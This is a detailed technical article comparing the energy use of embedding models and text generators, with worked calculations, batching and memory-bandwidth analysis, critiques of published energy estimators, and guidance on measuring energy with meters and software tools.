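# The energy cost of embedding models and text generation, and how to compare the environmental effects of AI tools

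## What embedding models and text generators do, and how their energy is counted

An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A generative model writes text by predicting one token after another. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of a word. Most people know generative models from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Embedding models are less visible, but web search and recommendation systems rely on them.

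Embedding models and text generators can often do the same job. For example, a company can send each complaint to the right department by comparing embeddings or by asking a generative model to name the department. The generative model usually uses far more energy per request. Anyone choosing between them therefore faces the question of how much energy each uses for the same work. They also face the question of whether that figure should decide the choice, since a tool may also change what people do away from the computer, for example by sparing them a car trip.

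### One sentence through an embedding model

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is a small embedding model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. To process the sentence "The capital of China is Beijing.", the software first splits it into about seven tokens, which then go through all 28 layers of the model together. One run of data through all the layers is called a forward pass, and an embedding model needs only one for each text.

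After the last layer, each token has its own list of numbers, or vector, and the model has to reduce these vectors to one. In the models described by Zhang, Li and colleagues in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), the software adds an end marker to the text and keeps only the vector at that position. Each token in these models draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last position reflects the whole text. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) lists keeping the last vector as the most common method for embedding models built on text generators. Google's *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) instead averages the vectors of all the tokens. With either method, the length of the final vector doesn't depend on the length of the text. For the small Qwen model it is up to 1,024 numbers, whether the text is a short sentence or a thirty-page contract.

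An embedding is useful only in comparison with others. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes the usual measure as cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The calculation multiplies the vectors number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. In an example on the model's download page from Qwen, the Alibaba team behind it, the question "What is the capital of China?" scores 0.76 against the Beijing sentence and 0.14 against a short text about gravity, so a search system would return the Beijing sentence first.

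Comparing two vectors takes about a thousand multiplications, far less computation than a forward pass through 600 million parameters. A search system embeds its documents once and keeps the vectors, so a new query needs only one forward pass over a handful of tokens, plus the comparisons.

Search is the best-known use of embedding models. Matching works the same way and can find, for instance, two records that describe the same product. For classification, the software can give a text the label of the examples closest to it. The output is always a score, a ranking or a label rather than new text.

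### One question through a generative model

A generative model answers a question such as "What is the capital of China?" in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, in one forward pass. This pass also fills the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the prompt again at every later step. In decode, the model generates its output, with one forward pass for each token. The answer "The capital of China is Beijing." takes about seven passes, and a 500-word draft takes roughly 700. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and can take thousands of passes.

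Decode usually takes most of the energy, because the processor has to fetch the model from memory again for every token. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that total energy rose almost exactly in line with the number of output tokens.

The extra passes produce new text, such as answers, drafts, summaries and chains of reasoning. A generative model can also do the tasks of an embedding model by replying with a label or with "yes" or "no". Many products use both kinds of model. In retrieval-augmented generation, an embedding model finds relevant passages and a generative model writes an answer from them, so the tool's energy use includes both steps.

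The energy of a request also depends on batch size, the number of requests that a processor handles at the same time. Requests in one batch share the energy used to fetch the model from memory. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, compared batches of sixteen with single requests, for answers of ten tokens. Batching cut the energy per output token by a factor of 6.3 with prompts of 512 tokens, but by a factor of only 1.2 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. A figure for the energy of a request therefore means little without the batch size and the length of the text.

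### Why an embedding model need not be small

Many embedding models are smaller than text generators, but size does not always explain their lower energy use, because many current ones were built from text generators. Alibaba's team built Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B from a generative model of the same size, and the series also includes models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. EmbeddingGemma, with about 300 million parameters, is based on Google's generative Gemma 3.

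Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, tested why adapting text generators into embedding models works. They trained pairs of models matched in size, data and procedure. Each pair had an encoder, the older basis for embedding models, which learns by filling in hidden words, and a decoder, which learns by predicting the next word, as text generators do. When both were trained from scratch, the encoder made better embeddings on average in every setting. But a decoder already trained on about 10 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more text than the pairs were trained on, beat them both. So developers adapt generative models largely because others have already trained them on so much text.

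The older design keeps some advantage in speed. The encoders of Okada and colleagues handled 1.2 to 1.5 times as many texts per second as decoders of the same size. That is a small gap beside the difference between one forward pass and several hundred. (They switched off the decoders' key-value cache for this test, since an embedding model has no later tokens that could reuse it.)

The two kinds of tool differ mostly in what they compute. An embedding model uses less energy than a generator of the same size because it skips the decode phase. But an embedding model with 8 billion parameters may well use more energy on a long document than a generator with 1 billion that replies with one word.

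### Watts, joules and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 Wh in five hours. Researchers often report energy in joules instead. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

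In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) ran Llama 3.1, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the type that runs most AI models. Prefill for a prompt of about 112,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, took 3.54 seconds and used 1,005 joules.

- Energy: 1,005 / 3,600 = 0.28 Wh, enough to run the 40-watt bulb for 25 seconds.
- Average power: 1,005 / 3.54 = 284 watts, as much as seven such bulbs.

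The processor drew a lot of power but used little energy because it was busy for such a short time. With less efficient software, the same model on the same type of processor needed 7,600 joules for a prompt of the same length.

### The functional unit: energy per what?

Comparing the energy use of two tools requires measuring it for the same amount of useful work. Life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects, calls this the functional unit. *The Product, Functional Unit and Reference Flows in LCA*, a Danish government guideline, gives the example of lighting 10 square metres at a stated brightness for 50,000 hours. Bulbs are then compared by how many of each type the job takes, which includes replacements for those that burn out early. For AI tools, the functional unit might be one document correctly classified.

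Energy per output token can be a very misleading way to compare AI tools. When Vellaisamy and colleagues increased a small Llama model's output from 10 to 512 tokens per request, energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the fixed energy use of each request was spread over more tokens. But energy per request rose about fivefold, from roughly 74 to 371 joules. The longer answer therefore looks more efficient per token, even if the user needed only ten tokens. The measure also cannot be applied to embedding models, which generate no tokens.

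The unit should also account for quality. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, counted only tokens from responses that met a set standard of quality and speed. With a low standard and light traffic, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters emitted less carbon per token than one with 32 billion. The smaller model emitted more than 1.8 times as much as the larger one under the highest standard, because too few of its responses passed. An article from the Green Software Foundation, an industry body that maintains a standard for the carbon emissions of software, argues for counting completed tasks and outcomes instead of tokens. Comparing embedding models with text generators requires this approach.

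### Four system boundaries

Two people can carefully measure the energy used by the same request and get different answers because they count different equipment. The system boundary is the list of equipment and activities whose energy or emissions an estimate includes. Four system boundaries are common.

**Processor-only measurements** count the energy used by the GPU or other AI chip. AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme, ranks models by GPU energy on ten tasks, including text generation, text classification and sentence similarity. This is a fair way to rank models run on the same hardware, but it understates the electricity a meter would record.

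**Whole server.** The machine around the AI chips has ordinary processors and memory as well, and they draw power throughout.

An estimate for the whole data centre also includes the remaining computing equipment, idle machines kept ready for peaks in demand, cooling, and losses in power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the usual measure of cooling and conversion losses. It is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.1 means that for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, another 0.1 kilowatt-hour goes to overhead. Idle machines count as computers in this ratio, so a data centre where half the machines are idle can still have an excellent PUE.

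A **life cycle** assessment also includes the manufacture, transport and disposal of the hardware, which *BIRDS* (2026), a study of language models and biodiversity, groups together as embodied impact. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) argues that the impact counted for each functional unit should also include its share of the impact of training the model and of the experiments behind it.

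The choice matters a good deal. *Measured from the feed* (2026), an analysis of AI video generation, multiplies GPU energy by 1.53 to get to the server, by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, and by a PUE that averages 1.49 in a European survey. Applied to the novel-length prompt, as a rough illustration only, these factors give:

| Boundary | Energy for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Processor only | 0.28 Wh |
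| Whole server | 0.43 Wh |
| Whole data centre | 0.73 Wh |
| Life cycle | 0.73 Wh, plus shares of manufacture, disposal and training |

On these factors the GPU accounts for only about 40% of the total, but the share is higher in Google's data centres. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that a median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 Wh, of which 58% went to the AI chips, 25% to ordinary processors and memory, 10% to idle machines and 8% to overhead. Much of the difference in share comes from Google's average PUE of 1.09. The paper also reports that a narrow, benchmark-style method would have given 0.10 Wh. That figure is lower partly because of its narrower boundary and partly because it draws on only the most efficient tenth of data centres.

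Analysts usually express the manufacturing share in emissions rather than watt-hours. Wu and colleagues spread the emissions from making a device evenly over its lifetime, typically five to seven years, and assign each request a portion based on how long it occupies the device. For ordinary business computers, earlier analyses cited in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) put this share at 2 to 8% of lifetime emissions. The share will grow as electricity gets cleaner, and the estimates are uncertain.

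Even the widest of these boundaries covers the tool but not the behaviour of the people who use it. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) criticises treating a saving on one operation as proof that the whole system is becoming sustainable. Large data centres have cut their PUE to about 1.1 or 1.2, but their total energy use has kept growing. Data centre meters also don't record the trips people skip or the extra purchases they make because of what a tool told them. Estimates of these system-level effects have to start from people's behaviour.

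## Calculating energy from model size and text length

The energy a model uses to process a text can be roughly estimated from the model's parameter count, the text's length and the processor's data sheet. The parameter count and text length give the approximate number of operations. Dividing that number by the processor's speed gives the running time, and multiplying the time by the processor's power draw gives the energy. This estimate covers only the processor.

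### Counting the operations

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model that writes code, explains that the processor multiplies an input by the parameter, then adds the product to a running sum. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token, or 2 × N × T for a text of T tokens.

Training takes more computation because it adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6N per token for training only. Both figures appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a common reference for them.

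The 2N rule leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. To account for it, *Scaling Laws* adds 2 × number of layers × context length × model width, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with 36 layers and a width of 4,096, attention adds about 2% to the 2N estimate at 1,024 tokens but nearly 60% at 32,000, so the 2N rule is accurate enough for a web page but much too low for a book.

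N also leaves out the table that holds a starting vector for each token in the vocabulary, since the model only looks these vectors up. In a small embedding model with a large vocabulary, that table can make up a large share of the advertised parameter count.

### From operations to energy

A processor can do only so many operations per second, and its memory can deliver only so many bytes per second. It can load parameters while it calculates, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

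- Computing time = operations / computing speed
- Loading time = bytes moved / memory bandwidth
- Energy = power × the larger of these two times

Piotr Mazurek published a worked example in 2025 on Tensor Economics, a website about the costs of running AI models. It uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest model in Alibaba's series, on an Nvidia H100 processor.

- **Operations:** 2 × 8 billion × 1,024 = 16.4 trillion for a text of 1,024 tokens.
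- **Computing time:** about 21 milliseconds (ms). This corresponds to 780 trillion operations per second, roughly 80% of the H100's rated maximum for 16-bit numbers.
- **Loading time:** about 4.6 ms. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes (GB), and the memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second.

Computing takes longer, so the processor should handle one text every 21 ms, or about 48 per second. Mazurek measured 25.3 per second, which is 40 ms each. A gap this size is not unusual, because real software rarely uses a processor's full capacity.

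The H100 has a power limit of 700 watts. If it drew that much throughout, each embedding used 700 / 25.3 ≈ 28 joules (0.008 Wh), or about 0.027 joules per token.

A measurement by Vellaisamy and colleagues supports this figure. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an H200, which is similar to the H100 but has faster memory. Processing sixteen 2,048-token prompts and producing one output token for each took 1,028 joules, or 0.031 joules per prompt token.

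### Why writing a token takes so much longer

On Mazurek's figures, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4.6 ms per decode step at batch size 1, because each step loads all 16 GB of parameters again. The computation for one token takes only 21 ms / 1,024 = 0.02 ms, so the arithmetic units are idle for almost all of the step while the parameters load. Writing a token therefore takes more than 200 times as long as embedding one in a long text, even though both need the same 16 billion operations.

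If a generator of this size reads a 1,024-token prompt and writes 100 tokens, prefill takes 21 ms and produces the first output token. The other 99 tokens take about 455 ms, so the whole request takes 23 times as long as embedding the same text. A one-token reply would take no longer than the embedding.

The gap in energy is smaller than the gap in time because a processor draws less power while it waits for memory. Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded an average of 559 watts when the Llama model mostly read prompts and 273 watts when it also wrote 128 tokens per request. Assuming 700 watts for both kinds of work therefore exaggerates how much more energy the generator uses. Single requests with 512 output tokens used 4.9 joules per output token on the same H200, about 155 times the 0.031 joules used per prompt token.

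When Vellaisamy and colleagues increased the output from one token to 512 for the batch of sixteen long prompts, total energy rose from 1,028 to 11,455 joules. The additional output used about 91% of the total.

### The crossover length

An embedding model gains its per-token advantage by spreading one load of the parameters over many tokens. A short text has few tokens to spread it over. The point at which loading and computing take equally long follows from the two formulas above. At two bytes per parameter, loading takes 2N / bandwidth and computing takes 2NT / speed. Setting them equal gives

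T = computing speed / memory bandwidth.

The number of parameters cancels out, so the crossover depends on the processor, not the model's size. With Mazurek's figures, it is 780 / 3.35, or roughly 230 tokens. It would be about 295 tokens at the H100's full rated speed, and about 175 for the H200 used in Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, which has faster memory. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the crossover if the processor still computed at the 16-bit rate.

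Below the crossover, shortening the text saves almost no energy. A ten-token search query needs only 0.2 ms of computing in the 8-billion-parameter model, but the processor still takes 4.6 ms to load the model's weights. At 700 watts, that is about 3 joules, as much as a generator uses to write one token at batch size 1. The embedding model still uses less energy than a generator that writes a fifty-token answer, because it needs only one pass.

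In practice, short texts are even less efficient than this. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) timed the small Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on texts of about 5 and about 512 tokens. When it embedded texts one at a time, the model processed 50 short texts per second and 48 long ones, even though the long texts had about 100 times as many tokens.

Memory bandwidth doesn't explain that result, because an H100 can load the model's roughly 1.2 GB in less than 0.4 ms, and each embedding took 20 ms. The GPU was hardly busy in most of Verma's samples, which suggests that the time went to the CPU and the software that prepares each request. Verma did not profile that part of the system, so the cause is uncertain. The GPU draws power even when idle. Verma measured about 69 watts for an idle H100, which comes to 1.4 joules over 20 ms, several times what the bandwidth calculation would give even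 at full power.

The same overhead distorts comparisons between small and large generators. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B, but Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, for single requests with short outputs, the larger model used only 2.5 times as much energy per output token. The calculation works best for large models and busy processors. For a small model on a nearly idle processor, it gives only a lower limit, and the true figure may be many times higher.

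### How batching narrows the gap

Batching lets a generator spread the cost of loading too. Verma measured the effect on one H100 with a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are joules per output token, with idle power included:

| Model | Batch size 1 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Reduction from 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 47 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.03 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 44 times |
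| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 43 times |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.227 | 36 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 32 times |

Verma gives the reduction as 43 to 47 times, but that range fits only the first three models. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the N in the 2N rule counts only those parameters. Batching probably helps this model less because different requests use different parts of it, so the processor has to load more of the model at each step.

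The energy gap between generating and embedding a token depends heavily on batch size. Llama 3.1 8B used about 130 times as much energy to generate a token at batch size 1 as Vellaisamy and colleagues measured for reading one, and about three times as much at batch size 64. These ratios are approximate because the two measurements come from different processors. A claim that generating a token takes a hundred times as much energy as embedding one may therefore be right for a single user with a private server, but it would be wrong for a busy commercial service.

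The crossover calculation implies that a generator would need to process about 230 requests at once before computing took as long as loading the parameters. There often isn't enough memory for that many, because each request has its own key-value cache, which grows with the text. Verma found that an 80 GB H100 running Qwen3-14B had room for 245,088 tokens of cache. That is enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens each, or 7 requests of 32,768 tokens each.

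The processor also has to read the cache. In that setup, the parameters take about 28 GB and the cache can take up to about 40 GB. When the cache is full, each decode step reads more data from the cache than from the parameters, and requests with different texts cannot share the cache reads. This explains why Vellaisamy and colleagues saw the benefit of batching shrink with longer prompts.

Batching helps embedding models as well. When the batch grew from 1 to 512 texts, Verma's small Qwen model went from 50 to 3,346 short texts per second, and from 48 to 988 long ones. For the long texts, the 2N rule with Mazurek's computing speed gives a limit of about 1,270 per second, so the model reached about 78% of it. Anyone embedding a large collection of documents can use large batches because nobody is waiting for a particular document, but a search query usually has to be processed immediately.

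Software matters nearly as much as batch size. Running Qwen3-8B on the same H100 with the same prompts, Verma got 24 tokens per second with a standard software library handling one request at a time, 654 with the same library in batches of 32, and 13,393 with vLLM, a program built for serving many users. The calculation cannot predict these differences because it gives only the maximum speed that good software approaches.

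### Long outputs

Vellaisamy and colleagues explain why a longer answer can take less energy per token but more in total by splitting the energy of a batch into two parts:

Energy = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per decode step

The fixed part covers prefill and the set-up for generation. For Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, with sixteen requests and prompts of 512 tokens, their fit gives 84 joules of fixed energy and 9.7 joules per step. By this fit, increasing the output from ten to 512 tokens per request lowers the energy per token from 1.13 to 0.62 joules but raises the batch total from 181 to about 5,040 joules. The fit is rough for short outputs, where it was 28% below the measured value.

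Eventually the energy per token rises again. In longer runs with the same model, batch size and prompt length, it went from 0.55 joules at 128 output tokens to 2.36 joules at 8,192. Every token that the model writes joins the cache, and every later token has to read it. The number of cache reads per request is

output × input + output × (output − 1) / 2,

with both lengths in tokens. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer this comes to about 375,000. A 5,000-token answer to the same prompt takes 15 million, which is 40 times as many reads for ten times the text. Reasoning models are the most exposed to this.

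*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) expresses these relationships as a formula with four fitted constants and terms for the model's design. The formula accounts separately for prefill, the cache and the remaining work of each decode step. Its average error was 12% across 13 generative models on H100 processors, without a separate fit for each model.

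They then applied it to agents, which carry out a task in many steps and resend a growing prompt each time. An agent's request took 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Caching the results for the repeated part of the prompt removed 93% of the prefill energy, but the request still took 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one, mainly because the processor had to read the long cache for each new token. An estimate based only on the number of words in an agent's final answer would miss nearly all of this.

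### An estimator with separate prices for computing and memory

Multiplying power by time requires a guess about power. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, avoid that guess by giving each operation and each transferred bit its own energy price:

Energy = operations × 0.52 picojoules + bits moved × 11.68 picojoules × a correction factor

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The energy figures are for the H100 and come from tests of its individual components. The memory term covers parameters and cache reads and writes. The correction factor accounts for memory working less efficiently with larger models.

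Without the correction factor, and with 2N operations per token, these energy rates give 8.5 joules for computing and 1.5 joules for memory traffic for Mazurek's 1,024-token text. For one token generated at batch size 1, they give 0.008 joules for computing and the same 1.5 joules for memory traffic. Most of the energy therefore goes to computing for the full text, but to memory traffic for the single generated token. The totals are too low because the two rates leave out idle power and the movement of data within the chip.

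Vartziotis and colleagues count six operations per parameter for every token and describe this as the usual figure for a forward pass, citing *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. That paper gives about two for a forward pass (2N) and six for training, so their computing term is three times too high.

The effect on their results for embedding models is easy to work out, because those come from a simplified formula that contains only the computing term. It multiplies operations by the energy price and adds 20% for input tokens. Their results also include an energy figure per request, but it assumes 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, and an embedding model writes no output. In joules, the difference looks like this:

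| Embedding model | Published, per request | Reading 500 tokens, six operations | Reading 500 tokens, two operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma (0.3 billion parameters) | 2.2 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| MXBAI Embed Large (0.3 billion) | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 3.7 | 1.12 | 0.37 |

The published per-request figure for the Qwen model is about ten times what the formula gives when it uses the correct coefficient and excludes output the model doesn't produce.

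The correction can make the estimate less accurate, though. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the published formula gives 0.030 joules per input token, close to the 0.027 from Mazurek's example and the 0.031 that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured. Counting two operations per parameter would give only 0.010. The published formula counts too many operations but underestimates the energy per operation, and these errors happen to roughly cancel.

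That luck does not hold in every case. In Verma's batched test of the small Qwen model, an H100 embedded 988 long texts per second. Running at its full 700 watts, it would use 0.71 joules per text, an upper limit that falls between the two estimates in the table. For texts embedded one at a time, the energy the H100 draws at idle would alone exceed both estimates.

The 20% added for input tokens is a more serious problem for comparing tools. It makes the estimated energy for processing an input token higher than for generating an output token for every model on the list, while the measurements above show the opposite, even at batch size 64. A comparison based on these estimates would be biased against embedding models, which only process input.

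For whole requests to text generators, Vartziotis and colleagues use a version of the formula with terms for both computing and memory. They fitted the memory term to the measured energy left after subtracting computing, so the wrong coefficient, which overstates computing, also understates memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 500 tokens in and 500 out, the measured total was 33 joules. At six operations per parameter, computing accounts for 25 joules, leaving 8 for everything else. At two operations, computing would account for 8, leaving 25. The estimated total is about right either way, but their finding that computing uses most of the energy in most requests depends on the mistake.

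The adjusted memory term also makes little physical sense for single requests, which they say they model. It implies that the processor fetches only about 4% of an 8-billion-parameter model from memory over the whole request. At batch size 1, generating a 500-token answer requires fetching the entire model about 500 times. They attribute the reduction partly to on-chip caching, but such a cache holds tens of megabytes and the model takes up 16 GB.

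More likely, the measurements they matched came from a server handling many requests at once. Their estimate for this request is 42 joules. According to Verma's figures, Qwen3-8B uses about 50 joules to write 500 tokens at batch size 64 and 2,350 joules at batch size 1. The estimator is therefore reasonably accurate for a busy server, but its estimate is about 55 times too low for a single user.

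### Adding up every component

In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in principle to estimating energy by multiplying power by time. They report runs on an Nvidia A100 that took almost equally long but differed in energy use by up to 6.6 times. When one part of the chip limits the speed of a run, work done by other parts can use more energy without adding time, so no single power figure can fit all runs.

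TokenJoule, the tool by Karfakis and colleagues, reconstructs the steps that the software sends to the processor. It counts the operations and the bytes that move through each level of memory, multiplies each count by a published figure for the energy used per operation or byte, and adds the energy from idle power over the run. These figures come from the same component tests that Vartziotis and colleagues used. But Karfakis and colleagues did not adjust anything to match the measured energy use of language models.

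The 2N rule counts only useful operations, so it leaves out padding, which matters most for small batches. The arithmetic units work on blocks of fixed size, and when there are too few requests for a full block, they fill the rest with zeros. For Llama 3.1 8B, this padding raised the number of operations during decode up to 64-fold. The padding and the extra data movement it caused accounted for up to about a fifth of the energy used above idle.

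TokenJoule is considerably more accurate in the published tests. Its average error was 3.4% over 84 runs of text generators on a single A100 and 6.8% over 32 runs on several A100s. On 81 measurements by another team, its average error was 9.5%, compared with 16.1% for that team's own tool, EnergyLens. Vartziotis and colleagues report errors of 5 to 27%, but for only four cases, all from the study they had used to adjust their estimator. Two of these cases, models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, used the same estimate.

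Nobody has run the two tools on the same set of measurements, so the difference in their accuracy is approximate. Karfakis and colleagues checked energy only on the A100. On the H100 they checked operation and byte counts, which had an average error of 6.6%. None of the accuracy tests for TokenJoule, the SIMPLE law or the Vartziotis estimator included an embedding model.

The simple calculation is often accurate enough for choosing between an embedding model and a text generator, provided the batch size is known. An error of 10% or even 50% rarely changes which tool uses less energy when the two differ twentyfold. A wrong assumption about batch size can change the generator's estimated energy more than fortyfold, and refining the formula doesn't correct that error.

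## Measuring energy on your own hardware, and what benchmarks found

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can measure its energy use with a plug-in electricity meter or a few lines of code. The measurement includes software overhead and idle power, which a calculation from model size leaves out. People without the hardware can use published benchmarks, but these fix the batch size and text lengths, often at values far from everyday use.

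### How to measure one task

1. Fix the workload. Collect several hundred real texts and give the same ones to every tool. For a text generator, also fix the prompt, the maximum output length and the sampling settings, since these affect how many tokens it writes. Use the same processor and numerical precision for each tool, and the batch size you expect in practice.
2. Warm up. The first requests take longer because the software is still loading the model and preparing its code. PyPI's *AI Energy Benchmarks*, the page of a software package for such tests, recommends running the test twice and using the second result.
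3. Read the energy before and after the whole run, and subtract. Recent Nvidia processors keep a running total in millijoules, which programs can read through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). With a wall meter, note the display at the start and end.
4. Measure the idle power for a few minutes with the model loaded, and decide whether to subtract it.
5. Repeat the run at least three times, and report the average and the spread.
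6. Divide the energy by the amount of useful work, such as the number of documents classified. Report the hardware, the precision, the batch size, the average input and output lengths in tokens, and whether the figure includes idle power.

The run should last minutes rather than seconds. If a wall meter shows only whole watt-hours, the run needs to use about 100 Wh to keep the rounding error near 1%. A computer that draws 300 watts takes 20 minutes to use that much.

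Whether to subtract idle power depends on why the machine is on. The measurement should include idle power for a server that exists only for this task, but the energy used above idle is the better figure for an office computer that would be on anyway. The choice matters most for lightly used machines. For Verma's small embedding model, idle power accounted for 1.4 joules per text when the processor handled texts one at a time, but only 0.02 joules in large batches.

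### What the measuring tools miss

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wall meter | The whole computer | Data centre cooling, and the split between components |
| CodeCarbon | GPU and CPU, from their own sensors or counters, plus an estimate for memory | Power supply losses, fans and other parts |
| Zeus | GPU and CPU, synchronised with the section of code under test | Most of the rest of the computer |
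| MLPerf Power | The whole system, with a physical power analyser | Most models, because it tests only a few for each task |
| Rated power × time | Running time only | Every change in power during the run |

CodeCarbon and Zeus are free software libraries. MLPerf Power is part of an industry benchmark that mainly ranks speed, and reporting energy is optional. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers need physical access to the machine to install a power analyser, which rules out most rented servers.

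The accuracy of software tools depends on the sensors they read. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia processors and found that the A100 and H100 sample their power during only 25% of the running time. For one program that ran for 325 milliseconds on an A100, Nvidia's monitoring tool gave readings anywhere from 80 to 200 watts. One embedding can take 20 milliseconds, so measuring a single request this way is close to meaningless. A run of several minutes averages out most of the gaps, unless the workload repeats in step with the sampling.

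The sensor's readings contain some error even under a steady load. Nvidia says the sensor is accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that it was accurate only to within 5%, which is 35 watts on a processor drawing 700 watts. If the readings for two tools differ by a few per cent, the tools may be using the same amount of energy.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked CodeCarbon against a wall meter that cost less than €10, using a camera and software to read the meter's display. The tests ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090. CodeCarbon's readings were always lower than the meter's, often by more than 100 watts, with errors of up to about 40%. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models* (2023) reports better results for training runs on three other machines, where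 CodeCarbon recorded between 80% and 102% of the meter's value. Such errors matter less when comparing two models on the same computer, because they affect both, than when estimating total electricity use.

CodeCarbon's settings can also change the result. In "process" mode, it counts only the power it attributes to the program under test. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for software developers, used this mode on a server with eight H100s, so its figures leave out the server's considerable idle power.

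Rated power is the least reliable basis for estimating energy use. Chung and colleagues found that multiplying a GPU's rated power by running time nearly always overestimated the energy it used. The largest error was for CodeGemma 2B, a small model for writing code, where the estimate was 4.1 times the measured value. Estimates for text generators are especially prone to this error because the GPU draws less power while it waits for memory.

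Fischer's results seem to show the opposite for large models, since rated power underestimated their consumption. But Fischer compared one component's rating with the consumption of the whole computer, which reached 534 watts. The 300-watt rating, taken from a widely used online calculator, was also well below Nvidia's figure of 450 watts for that card.

### AI Energy Score

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell carried out the first broad comparison of energy use across AI tasks in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023). They ran 88 models on ten tasks and found that text generation used an average of 47 Wh per 1,000 requests, compared with about 2 Wh for text classification. Luccioni now leads AI Energy Score, which turned the approach into a public rating scheme in February 2025.

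AI Energy Score has ten tasks. Five use text: generation, summarisation, question answering, classification and sentence similarity. The others are image classification, object detection, image generation, image captioning and speech recognition. Each task has 1,000 queries, drawn equally from three public datasets. The benchmark runs each model on all 1,000 queries ten times, using Nvidia H100s at batch size 1, and the score is the average GPU energy per 1,000 queries. CodeCarbon also records CPU and memory energy, but these do not affect the score.

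The table shows some results from the AI Energy Score leaderboard, with the energy per query converted to joules:

| Model | Kind | Parameters (billions) | Wh per 1,000 queries | Joules per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Embedding | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | Embedding | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| e5-large-v2 | Embedding | 0.3 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Embedding | 7 | 5.22 | 18.8 |
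| Llama 3.1 8B | Generator | 8 | 17.38 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Generator | 7 | 19.13 | 68.9 |

On these figures, Mistral-7B uses about 170 times as much energy per query as the smallest embedding model. Most of that gap comes from size. SFR-Embedding-Mistral, an embedding model that Salesforce built on Mistral-7B, uses a bit more than a quarter as much energy as Mistral-7B.

But even this pair is not directly comparable, because the tests differed in input length and numerical precision. The 1,000 queries for sentence similarity average 23 input tokens (22,919 in total), while those for text generation average 369 (369,139 in total), which raises the generators' energy use. However, the embedding models ran at 32-bit precision and the generators at 16-bit. At 32 bits, a model takes up twice as much memory and the processor computes more slowly, which raises the embedding models' energy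 use.

The energy per token shows how much these conditions matter. For SFR-Embedding-Mistral it is

5.22 × 3,600 / 22,919 = 0.82 joules per input token.

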